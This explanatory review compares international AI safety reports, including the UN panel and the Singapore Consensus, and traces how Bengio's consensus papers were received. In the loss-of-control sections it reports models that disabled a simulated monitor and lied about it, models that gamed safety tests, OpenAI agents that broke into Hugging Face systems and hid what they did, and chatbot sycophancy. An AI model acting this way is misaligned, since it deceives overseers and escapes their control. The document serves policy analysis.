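The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, which Bengio chaired. An interim version came out in May 2024, a few days before the *Science* paper. The full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to *International scientific report*, a page from Britain's technology department, DSIT. Bengio's team issued two short updates in autumn 2025. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, followed in February 2026.

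More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to 24 senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and government nominees. According to Bengio's abstract for the report, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) had one nominee each. The nominees give technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

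The United States is not on the 2026 list of 29, so its government had no nominee, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Those companies still had a say, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft.

Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all co-wrote the *Science* paper, were senior advisers, and Sören Mindermann advised Bengio on the science. But the senior advisers also included Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, and Alondra Nelson, who in 2023 wanted attention paid to present harms. Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh were in the writing group. They probably wouldn't all sign one argument about extinction, but they could work on this report because nobody has to endorse it. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, its chair, or of any contributor or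 government.

### What each edition covers

The interim version and both full editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy, rather than from misuse or the failure of any one system. The table shows where the two full editions put the main harms.

| Harm | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
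|---|---|---|
| Bias | Malfunctions | No section |
| False information a model makes up | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| Deliberate manipulation of opinion | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| Effects on jobs | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Privacy, copyright, the environment | Systemic risks | No section |
| Weaker judgement and dependence on AI | No section | Systemic risks |

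The 2025 International AI Safety Report put bias and loss of control in the same category because in both cases a system does something its developer didn't intend. This grouping fits the consensus papers' claim that present and future harms often share a cause. The 2026 edition keeps the category but no longer includes bias in it.

Bengio writes in his foreword that, after consulting widely, his team narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. He explains that a careful review helps most with these risks, because least is known about them, and that a UN panel now covers the wider effects. In their Bletchley declaration, governments had mentioned both frontier dangers and broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy, but the 2026 edition concentrates on the frontier dangers.

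The new boundary isn't entirely consistent. It still includes effects on jobs, which depend at least as much on employers as on frontier AI. Bias also needs more analysis, because few people outside the companies have the kind of access to general-purpose models that Obermeyer and his colleagues had to the health algorithm. The division of labour with the UN is a better defence of the boundary, but only if the UN panel examines bias in depth.

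Even after the cuts, the 2026 edition devotes a much smaller share of its discussion of risks to loss of control than either consensus paper does. Judging by the page numbers in its table of contents, loss of control takes up about 8 of the 51 pages on risks, or 16 per cent. Malicious use takes up about half and systemic risks about a quarter. In the *Science* paper, loss of control takes up 91 per cent of the passage on risks. The comparison is rough, because the report is a review and the paper is an argument, but it shows that a document can warn about loss of control and still cover other risks at length.

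### How the writers record disagreement

The 2026 edition states that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." Some experts think it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the result could be so severe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them.

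The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives evidence on loss of control that a reader can check, which makes it more useful than a statement that AI "could" end in extinction. It describes a laboratory test in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. It also reports that AI agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't get past unexpected obstacles, and it concludes that current systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control. The biggest change since the 2025 edition was that models had become better at recognising tests and finding loopholes in them, which made a good result on a safety test weaker evidence of safety than before.

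The report limits this section to cases in which an AI system actively undermines control. It covers the other route, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI, partly under human autonomy, next to evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. This connects a social harm to a gradual loss of control more closely than the consensus papers did.

The later reports also give detailed evidence on jobs. One study found that in the four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. Another found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. Economists disagree about future effects on jobs mainly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. The consensus papers don't cover any social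 harm in comparable detail.

A summary that says "some experts think this and others think that" doesn't show how many hold each view. It would be equally true whether one expert in twenty or half of them expected a loss of control. Surveys such as the one by Grace and her colleagues, whatever their faults, at least show how opinions are distributed.

The 2026 edition also covers evidence only up to December 2025, so its judgement that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control predates the escapes from OpenAI's tests in summer 2026. An annual report on AI will often be out of date like this, because the technology changes every few weeks.

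### A research agenda from Singapore

Singapore's government asked scientists which AI safety research was most needed. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025 and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries and led to an update by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

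Both times, the organisers started with a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. They sent it to the participants, collected comments in writing and in person, and revised it several times until it contained what they call points of broad consensus. They don't describe a vote or a way to register dissent. Anyone who strongly disagreed with an item could try to get it removed, but readers can't see which items were removed.

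Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee had co-written the *Science* paper, and Mindermann was one of the three lead writers. The wider group was far more mixed and included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Schneier and Sanders had counted among the "reformers" in 2023, also contributed.

The 2025 agenda divides the technical problems by the stage at which they arise:

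- **Risk assessment** is about measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack.
- **Development** is about specifying what a system should do, building it that way and checking that it works as specified.
- **Control** is about watching a system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The 2026 update adds societal resilience because incidents had kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. Kapoor and his colleagues consider societal resilience the most neglected defence.

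In a note for policymakers, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues group the research under seven policy areas. Two cover social harms: mental health, and child safety and abusive images, including apps that make fake nudes. None is about discrimination or lost jobs. For mental health, the researchers recommend real-world trials with a gradual release, as in medicine, and better ways to detect models that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. The other five areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI agents in the economy, freely downloadable models, and loss of control.

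The organisers' search for common ground may explain this. They stress "areas of mutual interest", where competing companies and countries lose little by working together, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Almost every government and company wants to stop the sexual abuse of children, but they agree much less about what counts as fair hiring or who should pay when a job disappears. A search for common ground will tend to leave out harms that rivals define differently, even if many people suffer from them.

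The agenda also excludes policy research and narrow AI systems, so neither the American health algorithm nor the Dutch benefits software would fall within it. It partly answers the first criticism by conceding that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that new research won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use it. That is fair, but it means the agenda deals with only part of the problem, and possibly not the most urgent part.

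### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in an August 2025 resolution. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, as Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The General Assembly asked them to document what scientists know, where they agree and where they disagree, in a way that is useful for policy without prescribing it.

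Most members are computer scientists, though the official list gives their countries and not their fields. They include Hoda Heidari and Aleksandra Korolova, who both study fairness in algorithms, the speciality missing among the 25 authors in *Science*. Members from other fields include the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online. Bengio is the only member who also co-wrote the *Science* paper.

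Bengio and Ressa co-chair the panel, and their statements on its first report show the range of risks it has to cover. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. Ressa was more concerned with the interests behind AI, and warned that what is pushing the technology ahead won't be what brings people its benefits.

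The panel published that preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers more kinds of harm than any of the other documents, including abuse images, suicides linked to chatbots, surveillance, election interference, jobs, electricity and water use, cyberattacks and loss of control. Much of it is about inequality between countries. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The consensus papers did not discuss harms like this.

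The report's discussions of alignment and sycophancy are relevant to the claim that present and future harms share causes. The panel lists bias, sycophancy, deception and loss of control together as failures of alignment, cases in which AI behaviour departs from human goals and values. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. People prefer answers that agree with them, so training that rewards what people like also rewards flattery. The panel connects sycophancy to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, though some of the evidence comes from families' allegations in unresolved court cases.

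Sycophancy is a better example of a shared cause than those Brauner and Chan used. It comes from a faulty reward, as in the argument about loss of control, and it affects the same general-purpose models that the consensus papers proposed regulating. A rule requiring developers to test for faulty rewards before release could help vulnerable teenagers now and might reveal something about more dangerous goals later. Such testing still wouldn't show how to stop a system that hides its goals from testers.

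Bias gets much less attention in the UN report, despite the two fairness specialists. The report discusses languages and the targeting of women with deepfakes at some length, but it has only a few lines on the right to non-discrimination and describes no case in which an algorithm refused someone a job or a benefit. Bengio's other team had dropped bias from the International AI Safety Report partly because the UN would cover such concerns. So far, discrimination by hiring and welfare software gets little coverage in either report.

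### Agreement and argument over the UN report

In a disclaimer, the panel describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This requires less agreement than a consensus paper but more than the International AI Safety Report, which nobody has to endorse at all. This approach lets 40 people with very different concerns publish together, but it may also let inconsistencies through. The panel states that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections, but some pages later, in a case study, it notes that experts dispute whether AI interfered in such cases.

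The panel contrasts a fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI with near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues had found no effect on overall employment in the United States either. The contrast may therefore come partly from comparing young workers with all workers, rather than from differences between the two countries.

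It is also hard to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel in effect makes recommendations when it calls for a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of whole systems, describes this as the "most urgent governance shift required", and writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer products. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that such bodies need to balance governments' desire for assessments that take political realities into account with scientists' need for freedom from political influence. He warns that institutions lose authority if they fail to keep that balance.

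Salvaggio (2026) criticises the UN panel's definition of AI in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also left it out, but kept the idea that someone designs the system. The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or designers. Salvaggio thinks this definition will carry into policy and make it harder to hold companies responsible. He also argues that warnings about existential risk work as free advertising for the industry, and sees Bengio's influence in the panel's wording.

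Salvaggio's criticism of the UN report repeats an argument about blame that the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" made in 2023. It is fair to the report's definition, because legislators do copy definitions, but it goes too far as a description of the whole report. The panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. His stronger point is that the case studies mostly use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. The report also has little about simple risk scores.

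The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, so the members couldn't assess autonomous weapons, though the *Science* paper had listed automated warfare among the risks. This is a large omission, but the panel states the limit openly and can't change it.

### Loss of control after the Hugging Face incident

The main paragraph on loss of control in the preliminary report is only about 80 words long. Less than three months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief, which covers the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The panel's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows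 it. He said "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory" in the summer of 2026.

The panel offers two readings of the incident. The simpler one, which is well supported, is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training can give agents their own goals and lead them to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. This second reading depends on what counts as an agent's own goal, since the models may only have pursued their hacking test too far.

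The reports also define loss of control differently. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The International AI Safety Report also requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. An escape that a company ends within days could therefore meet the first definition but not the second. The conclusion in February was that current systems can't cause a loss of control, and in September that the risk factors have come together. The change came partly from new evidence and partly from a lower threshold, so it overstates how much scientists changed their minds.

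The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Its practical suggestions come from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards are normal.

### Statements about catastrophe alone

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings of senior scientists, mostly from China and the West. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, the same month as the first consensus paper. The participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, the same share as in the consensus papers.

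In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its developers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on keeping advanced AI under human control.

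These statements contain little or nothing about discrimination or jobs, so the charge of distraction applies to them more directly than to the consensus papers. The best reply is that a narrow subject makes a joint statement possible, as it did for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Chinese and American scientists would find it hard to agree on surveillance or free expression, but neither country gains if an AI system escapes everyone's control. The narrow subject also means that the statements offer nothing to people already harmed by AI.

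### The documents compared

| Document | Authors | Procedure | Risks covered | Treatment of dissent | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper, 2024 | 25 invited researchers | Co-authors agree on one text; journal review | Mostly loss of control, some social harms and malicious use | People who disagree don't join | Yes, in detail |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | More than 30 writers under a chair | Governments nominate reviewers; the writers decide | Malicious use, unreliable AI, loss of control, jobs, human autonomy | Writers describe opposing views without counting them | No |
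| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | More than 100 contributors, including companies | Conference and several rounds of comments | Misuse, child safety, mental health, agents, loss of control | Writers keep what most participants accept | Only research priorities |
| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | 40 experts from all regions | Members agree on the text in broad terms | The widest range, but nothing military | No member has to endorse every point | Officially no, though some passages come close |
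| International Dialogues, 2023–2025 | Small groups of senior scientists | Meeting, then a joint statement | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | People who agree sign | Yes |

Texts that require firmer commitment from the people endorsing them tend to cover fewer subjects and make stronger demands. The *Science* authors and the dialogue participants committed themselves to specific policies, but mostly on risks that already worried them. The UN panel covers nearly everything, but with looser agreement and no official recommendation. The 2023 consensus paper combined broad coverage with strong demands, partly by devoting very few words to the social harms.

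The five documents that warn about loss of control share people and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main findings, and the Singapore organisers used it as a starting point for their draft. Bengio's three conditions for losing control closely match the three factors in his report from February. The documents' gaps are not independent either. The International AI Safety Report, the Singapore agenda and most of the UN report deal with general-purpose AI, while many of the best-documented cases of discrimination involve simpler software.

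The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could still fill that gap. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel has also named subjects for further briefs, including child safety, the environment, and AI in legal and judicial systems, where a biased risk score can affect how long someone stays in prison.

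## How the papers were received and used

### Press coverage

Reporters emphasised different parts of the short October 2023 paper. The Guardian led with legal liability for AI companies and the threat to social stability. TIME emphasised extreme risks, such as large-scale crime and terrorism. VentureBeat led with the proposal that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Next Web put loss of control in its headline, *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023). Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, quoted the call to "address ongoing harms and anticipate emerging risks" in the first sentence of *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*.

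Only the Guardian's story includes the claim that present and future harms share causes and remedies. The other four don't even include the word "discrimination". Common Dreams came closest, printing the paper's full list of social harms and ending with a Senate bill to label AI-generated content, but it left out the paper's statement that there is no need to choose between present and future harms. The four stories therefore reported the warning without the paper's answer to the criticism that warnings about future harms distract from present ones. VentureBeat also made the warning stronger, reporting that there was no way to keep rogue AI systems in check, whereas the paper said people "may be unable" to.

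The Next Web called the paper an open letter, as TIME did before its correction, and began by remarking that such letters were becoming more and more common. A Canadian report, The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, also called it a letter and recalled that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for spending up to as much on safety as on everything else. The paper's demand for a third is lower, so it may have been a compromise with more cautious co-authors, though none appears to have said so.

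In May 2024 journalists relied heavily on press releases, and the two main ones had different emphases. The University of Oxford's release devoted a whole section to catastrophe. It also presented the article as the first time such a large, international group had agreed on priorities for policymakers, although 24 of the 25 authors had published most of the same priorities in October 2023. Stuart Russell's line that advanced AI systems "are not toys" was also seven months old, and Common Dreams had already quoted it from the Guardian.

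In its release, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, listed injustice, instability, crime and surveillance before loss of control. Scimex, a science news site, reproduced that release as *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, below a summary in which its editors called losing control "perhaps the biggest risk of all". The paper does not rank the risks this way. The association also misstated the paper's main demand, asking companies for a third of "their budgets" instead of a third of their AI research budgets. SciTechDaily used Oxford's wording under the headline *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*.

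A news agency story led with governments moving too slowly. It ran in Ireland as the Irish Examiner's *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI*, in Malaysia as The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk* (2024), and in Ghana as Ghana News Agency's *World leaders must ‘get serious’ about AI, experts warn at summit*. All three reflect one reporter's choice of angle, so they are not independent reports.

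Dazed, a culture magazine, took the most sceptical tone. In *World leaders still aren’t taking the ‘extreme risks’ of AI seriously*, Waite (2024) called the paper's claims "doom-laden", though the sentences he had just quoted were about weak governance and neglected research. He put human extinction at the "more fantastical end of the scale". But he largely shared the authors' distrust of the industry. He linked the paper to the resignations of two leaders of OpenAI's safety team and to Scarlett Johansson's complaint that the company had imitated her voice, and asked whether such people should be designing powerful AI.

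The table shows how these stories treated the two ends of the papers' range of risks.

| Story | Social harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2023 | Not covered | Only in a closing quotation from Russell |
| VentureBeat, 2023 | Not covered | Covered at length |
| The Next Web, 2023 | Not covered | The main subject |
| Common Dreams, 2023 | Full list quoted | Quoted at length |
| Irish Examiner, 2024 | Only from the interim international report | Only as something experts disagree about |
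| Scimex, 2024 | Listed | Singled out as perhaps the biggest risk |
| Waite, 2024 | The reporter's own examples, such as elections | Mentioned several times |

These seven stories show that a reporter could write a mostly accurate story about budgets or slow governments and say almost nothing about the range of risks. The agency story in the Irish Examiner mentioned inequality and lost jobs only when it discussed the interim international report, not the paper in *Science*. Seven stories are too few to show how the press as a whole treated the papers, and they can't show what readers remembered.

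### Citations

On 31 May 2026, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's page for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* listed 232 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, or nearly ten a month in the two years since publication. The paper has probably been cited more often than that, because the count covers only the *Science* version and Scopus omits much of the work that AI researchers and think tanks publish directly online.

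The two versions are also easy to confuse because the preprint, first posted in October 2023, now carries the 2024 title. Sheehan's article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), therefore dates "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" to October 2023. A reader who follows such a reference would not learn that the first version had a broader title.

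The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* lists the paper as its third reference, after the extinction statement and Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Its references are numbered in the order they are cited, so it probably cites the paper early, as background on what worried experts think. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a study of how governments could prevent human extinction, also cites it. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list it with other works on catastrophe and human extinction, including an article that criticizes talk of existential risk for feeding AI hype.

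Bommasani cites the paper as an example of agreement within a small group, and Sheehan cites it as evidence of what senior Chinese scientists believe. In both cases, the names on the paper matter at least as much as its reasoning. This is a reasonable way to use a consensus paper, but it doesn't test whether the argument is right.

These five works can't represent all 232, and all five come from research on AI safety, expert opinion or policy. They don't show whether lawyers cite the paper for its liability proposals, or whether AI ethics researchers cite it at all. None of the five is known to use the claim that present and future harms share causes and remedies. Anyone citing that claim would have to use the preprint, because the printed article omits it.

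### Few published replies

No AI ethics scholar appears to have published a letter or article answering either paper by name, though a reply in a smaller journal or on a personal site could easily exist. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement appeared within days of the pause letter, but nothing comparable followed these papers. Hanna and Bender's article in Scientific American can't be a reply, because it first appeared online in August 2023, before either version came out, though the magazine printed it between the two.

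Ethics scholars may have stayed silent because they had spent much of 2023 making their case and saw no reason to repeat it. Another possible reason is that the papers acknowledged present harms, so critics could object only to how much emphasis those harms received, which is harder to prove than an omission.

AI safety and AI ethics also have few people in common. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces the shortest chains of co-authors that link researchers in one field to researchers in the other. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors are on 58 per cent of those chains, and removing the 100 best-connected people eliminated the most central links. Researchers may read work by people they don't write with, but a paper written mostly by computer scientists could plausibly circulate in AI safety without starting a discussion in AI ethics.

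Sceptics of extreme risk seem to have ignored the papers too. VentureBeat mentioned Yann LeCun's view that current AI doesn't require such urgent measures, but he was disagreeing with Bengio and Hinton's warnings generally, and the story quotes no response from him to this paper. Bengio and Russell answered critics of licensing in TIME, but those critics were also objecting to an existing idea rather than to the papers.

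Most responses that name the papers are informal, mostly friendly comments by people interested in AI safety. *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress [Linkpost]* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The writer judged the *Science* article one of the best single pieces for explaining the risks and called its proposals reasonable. The writer added that its authors' fame would affect how policymakers read it, but shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of whether it was true.

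The post consists mainly of long extracts, which include almost all of the passages on governance and loss of control but nothing on injustice or surveillance. The first extract ends just before the paper's discussion of AI's benefits and social harms. The next begins just after the list of social harms, with the explanation of how a system can end up with the wrong goal. The post also omits the nine research problems, including the one on bias.

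In a comment under the 2023 text by Bengio and colleagues, someone from the safety side objected to the idea of keeping governments and armies from using AI-powered manipulation. The commenter thought manipulation through social media was an important part of modern warfare, so a safety community that tried to take it away would be "asking to be stomped on in retaliation". The commenter preferred policies that left the American military's capabilities alone, and wanted safety researchers to protect themselves from manipulation instead.

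This reverses the charge of distraction, because the commenter feared that opposing a present harm would drive away the most powerful potential allies of the campaign against future ones. The political point is serious, because a regulator that threatens military programmes will meet more resistance than one that only tests chatbots. But the paper, which lists mass manipulation among the dangers, does not propose the ban that the commenter objected to. None of its authors seems to have replied.

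Another commenter in the same discussion valued the paper mainly because Chinese and Western scientists wrote it together. People often answer calls to slow AI down by saying that China would then reach advanced AI first, and the commenter thought that repeating this could create an arms race. The commenter also believed there was little discussion of technical AI risk in China, and hoped the Chinese authors' involvement would prompt their government to ask about their concerns.

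### Reception in China

That impression of China was out of date. According to Sheehan, prominent Chinese scientists began discussing such risks around 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directed a major AI laboratory and had lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper about self-improving machines. It warned that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

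The consensus papers' Chinese authors were well placed to be heard by policymakers. Sheehan describes Andrew Yao as perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Lan Xue chaired the expert committee that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Sheehan explains that academics have more say in technology policy in China than in the United States, where company executives tend to dominate the debate.

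Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang work, published a Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* alongside the English original. The introduction identifies all three by their Tsinghua posts, so it presented the paper to Chinese readers partly as the work of their country's leading university. The translation is based on the *Science* text, which lacks the paragraph on misinformation and discrimination.

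The university presents the translation as complete, but some of the demands changed on the way into Chinese:

- The English asks regulators to mandate whistleblower protections and incident reporting, along with registration of models and monitoring of supercomputers. The Chinese sentence keeps registration and monitoring but drops the first two.
- Governments should be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems in English, and to "manage" it in Chinese.
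- "Halt" became a word that usually means a temporary suspension.

The cuts in the Chinese translation are at least as likely to come from hasty condensing as from censorship. The translators also shortened harmless passages, and they kept more sensitive material, including pervasive surveillance and the warning that governments and armies might hand important roles to AI. Someone who read only the Chinese text would miss two of the measures that American states later wrote into law.

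AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 items in mainland Chinese media about four recent Western essays, none of which was a consensus paper. The summaries were generally credible and conveyed the essays' urgency, but often avoided subjects such as competition with the United States or the Communist Party's control. Xue has remained active in the international debate and took part in a panel on existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders.

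Chinese policy moved in the direction the papers recommended. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to always remain under human control. In a major policy document in July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders asked for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, listing the subject near food safety and biosecurity. These steps look less like a response to the papers given that Xue's committee had used nearly the same words about human control in 2021, so any influence Xue had on that phrase came before the paper.

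The wording is also ambiguous. Sheehan points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and that officials had long used it for matters such as political control of online content. He thinks the 2024 document does refer to large-scale threats to the public, but an official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy without naming the dangers of frontier AI.

In February 2025 Yao and Xue became leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the association as a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. It doesn't appear to test Chinese models itself. In their summary, the researchers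 credit the Bletchley summit and the extinction statement with making AI safety a respectable subject for Chinese policy, and don't mention the consensus papers. Yao and Xue's influence probably owes more to their positions and years of advocacy than to those papers.

### Parliaments, summits and official reports

Brauner, one of the paper's lead authors, made the clearest attempt to bring it to a parliament. His article *How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems* (2024) summarised the paper for *Science in Parliament*, a British magazine. The article shows how an author presented the work to politicians, but not whether any politician used it. According to Brauner's biographical note, his work has been cited in federal bills, but the note doesn't specify which work or which bills.

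Brauner cited the *Science* version but took much of his wording from the 2023 version, including the scenario in which AI plants security flaws and later exploits them. He wrote that misinformation and discrimination "are already evident today", which the printed *Science* article had dropped, and added rapid job losses to the list of dangers. Although he had more room and a general audience, he left out the 2023 paper's argument that society need not choose between present and future harms, and called autonomous AI "a particularly urgent issue".

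Brauner also narrowed the budget demand. The recommendation in *Science* was for public funders to put a third of their AI research money into safety and ethical use. In his version, governments should spend that third on the safety and ethical use of "frontier" AI, which would exclude research on the simpler software behind many cases of discrimination.

A House of Lords committee covered a similar range of risks in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published between the two papers. The committee drew on oral evidence from Russell and on the extinction statement when it discussed catastrophic and existential risk, and did not cite the October paper there. Russell told the committee that language models were a "piece of the puzzle" but not on the direct path to superintelligence, and that they still could not make and carry out long-term plans. He couldn't say with any certainty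 that fixing this would take more than 20 years.

The committee was much less worried than Russell. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. It wanted the government to keep monitoring them, but not to let them distract it from AI's opportunities and more immediate risks. The warning about distraction is associated with critics of the AI industry, but it was also useful to investors, and one of the witnesses who gave it was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

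The Lords report and the October paper both cite a study of chatbots and pandemic pathogens, work on a system that lets a language model plan chemistry experiments, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. These shared citations show only that both groups were reading the same literature, not that the paper influenced the report.

At the Seoul summit, companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI promised not to develop or deploy a model if it posed severe risks that they couldn't reduce. This promise closely resembles the if-then commitments in both papers. But the *Science* version appeared the day before the summit, almost certainly too late to affect a text that so many companies had to approve. The 2023 version came early enough to influence the promise, though Anthropic already had such a policy by then. An official record of the negotiations, or a negotiator who named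 the paper as a source, would be much better evidence of influence than the resemblance.

The best-documented use in an official assessment is the International AI Safety Report's citation of the paper by Bengio and his co-authors. Bengio chairs that report and several of his co-authors advised on it, so this ordinary academic citation doesn't show that an independent body found the argument persuasive.
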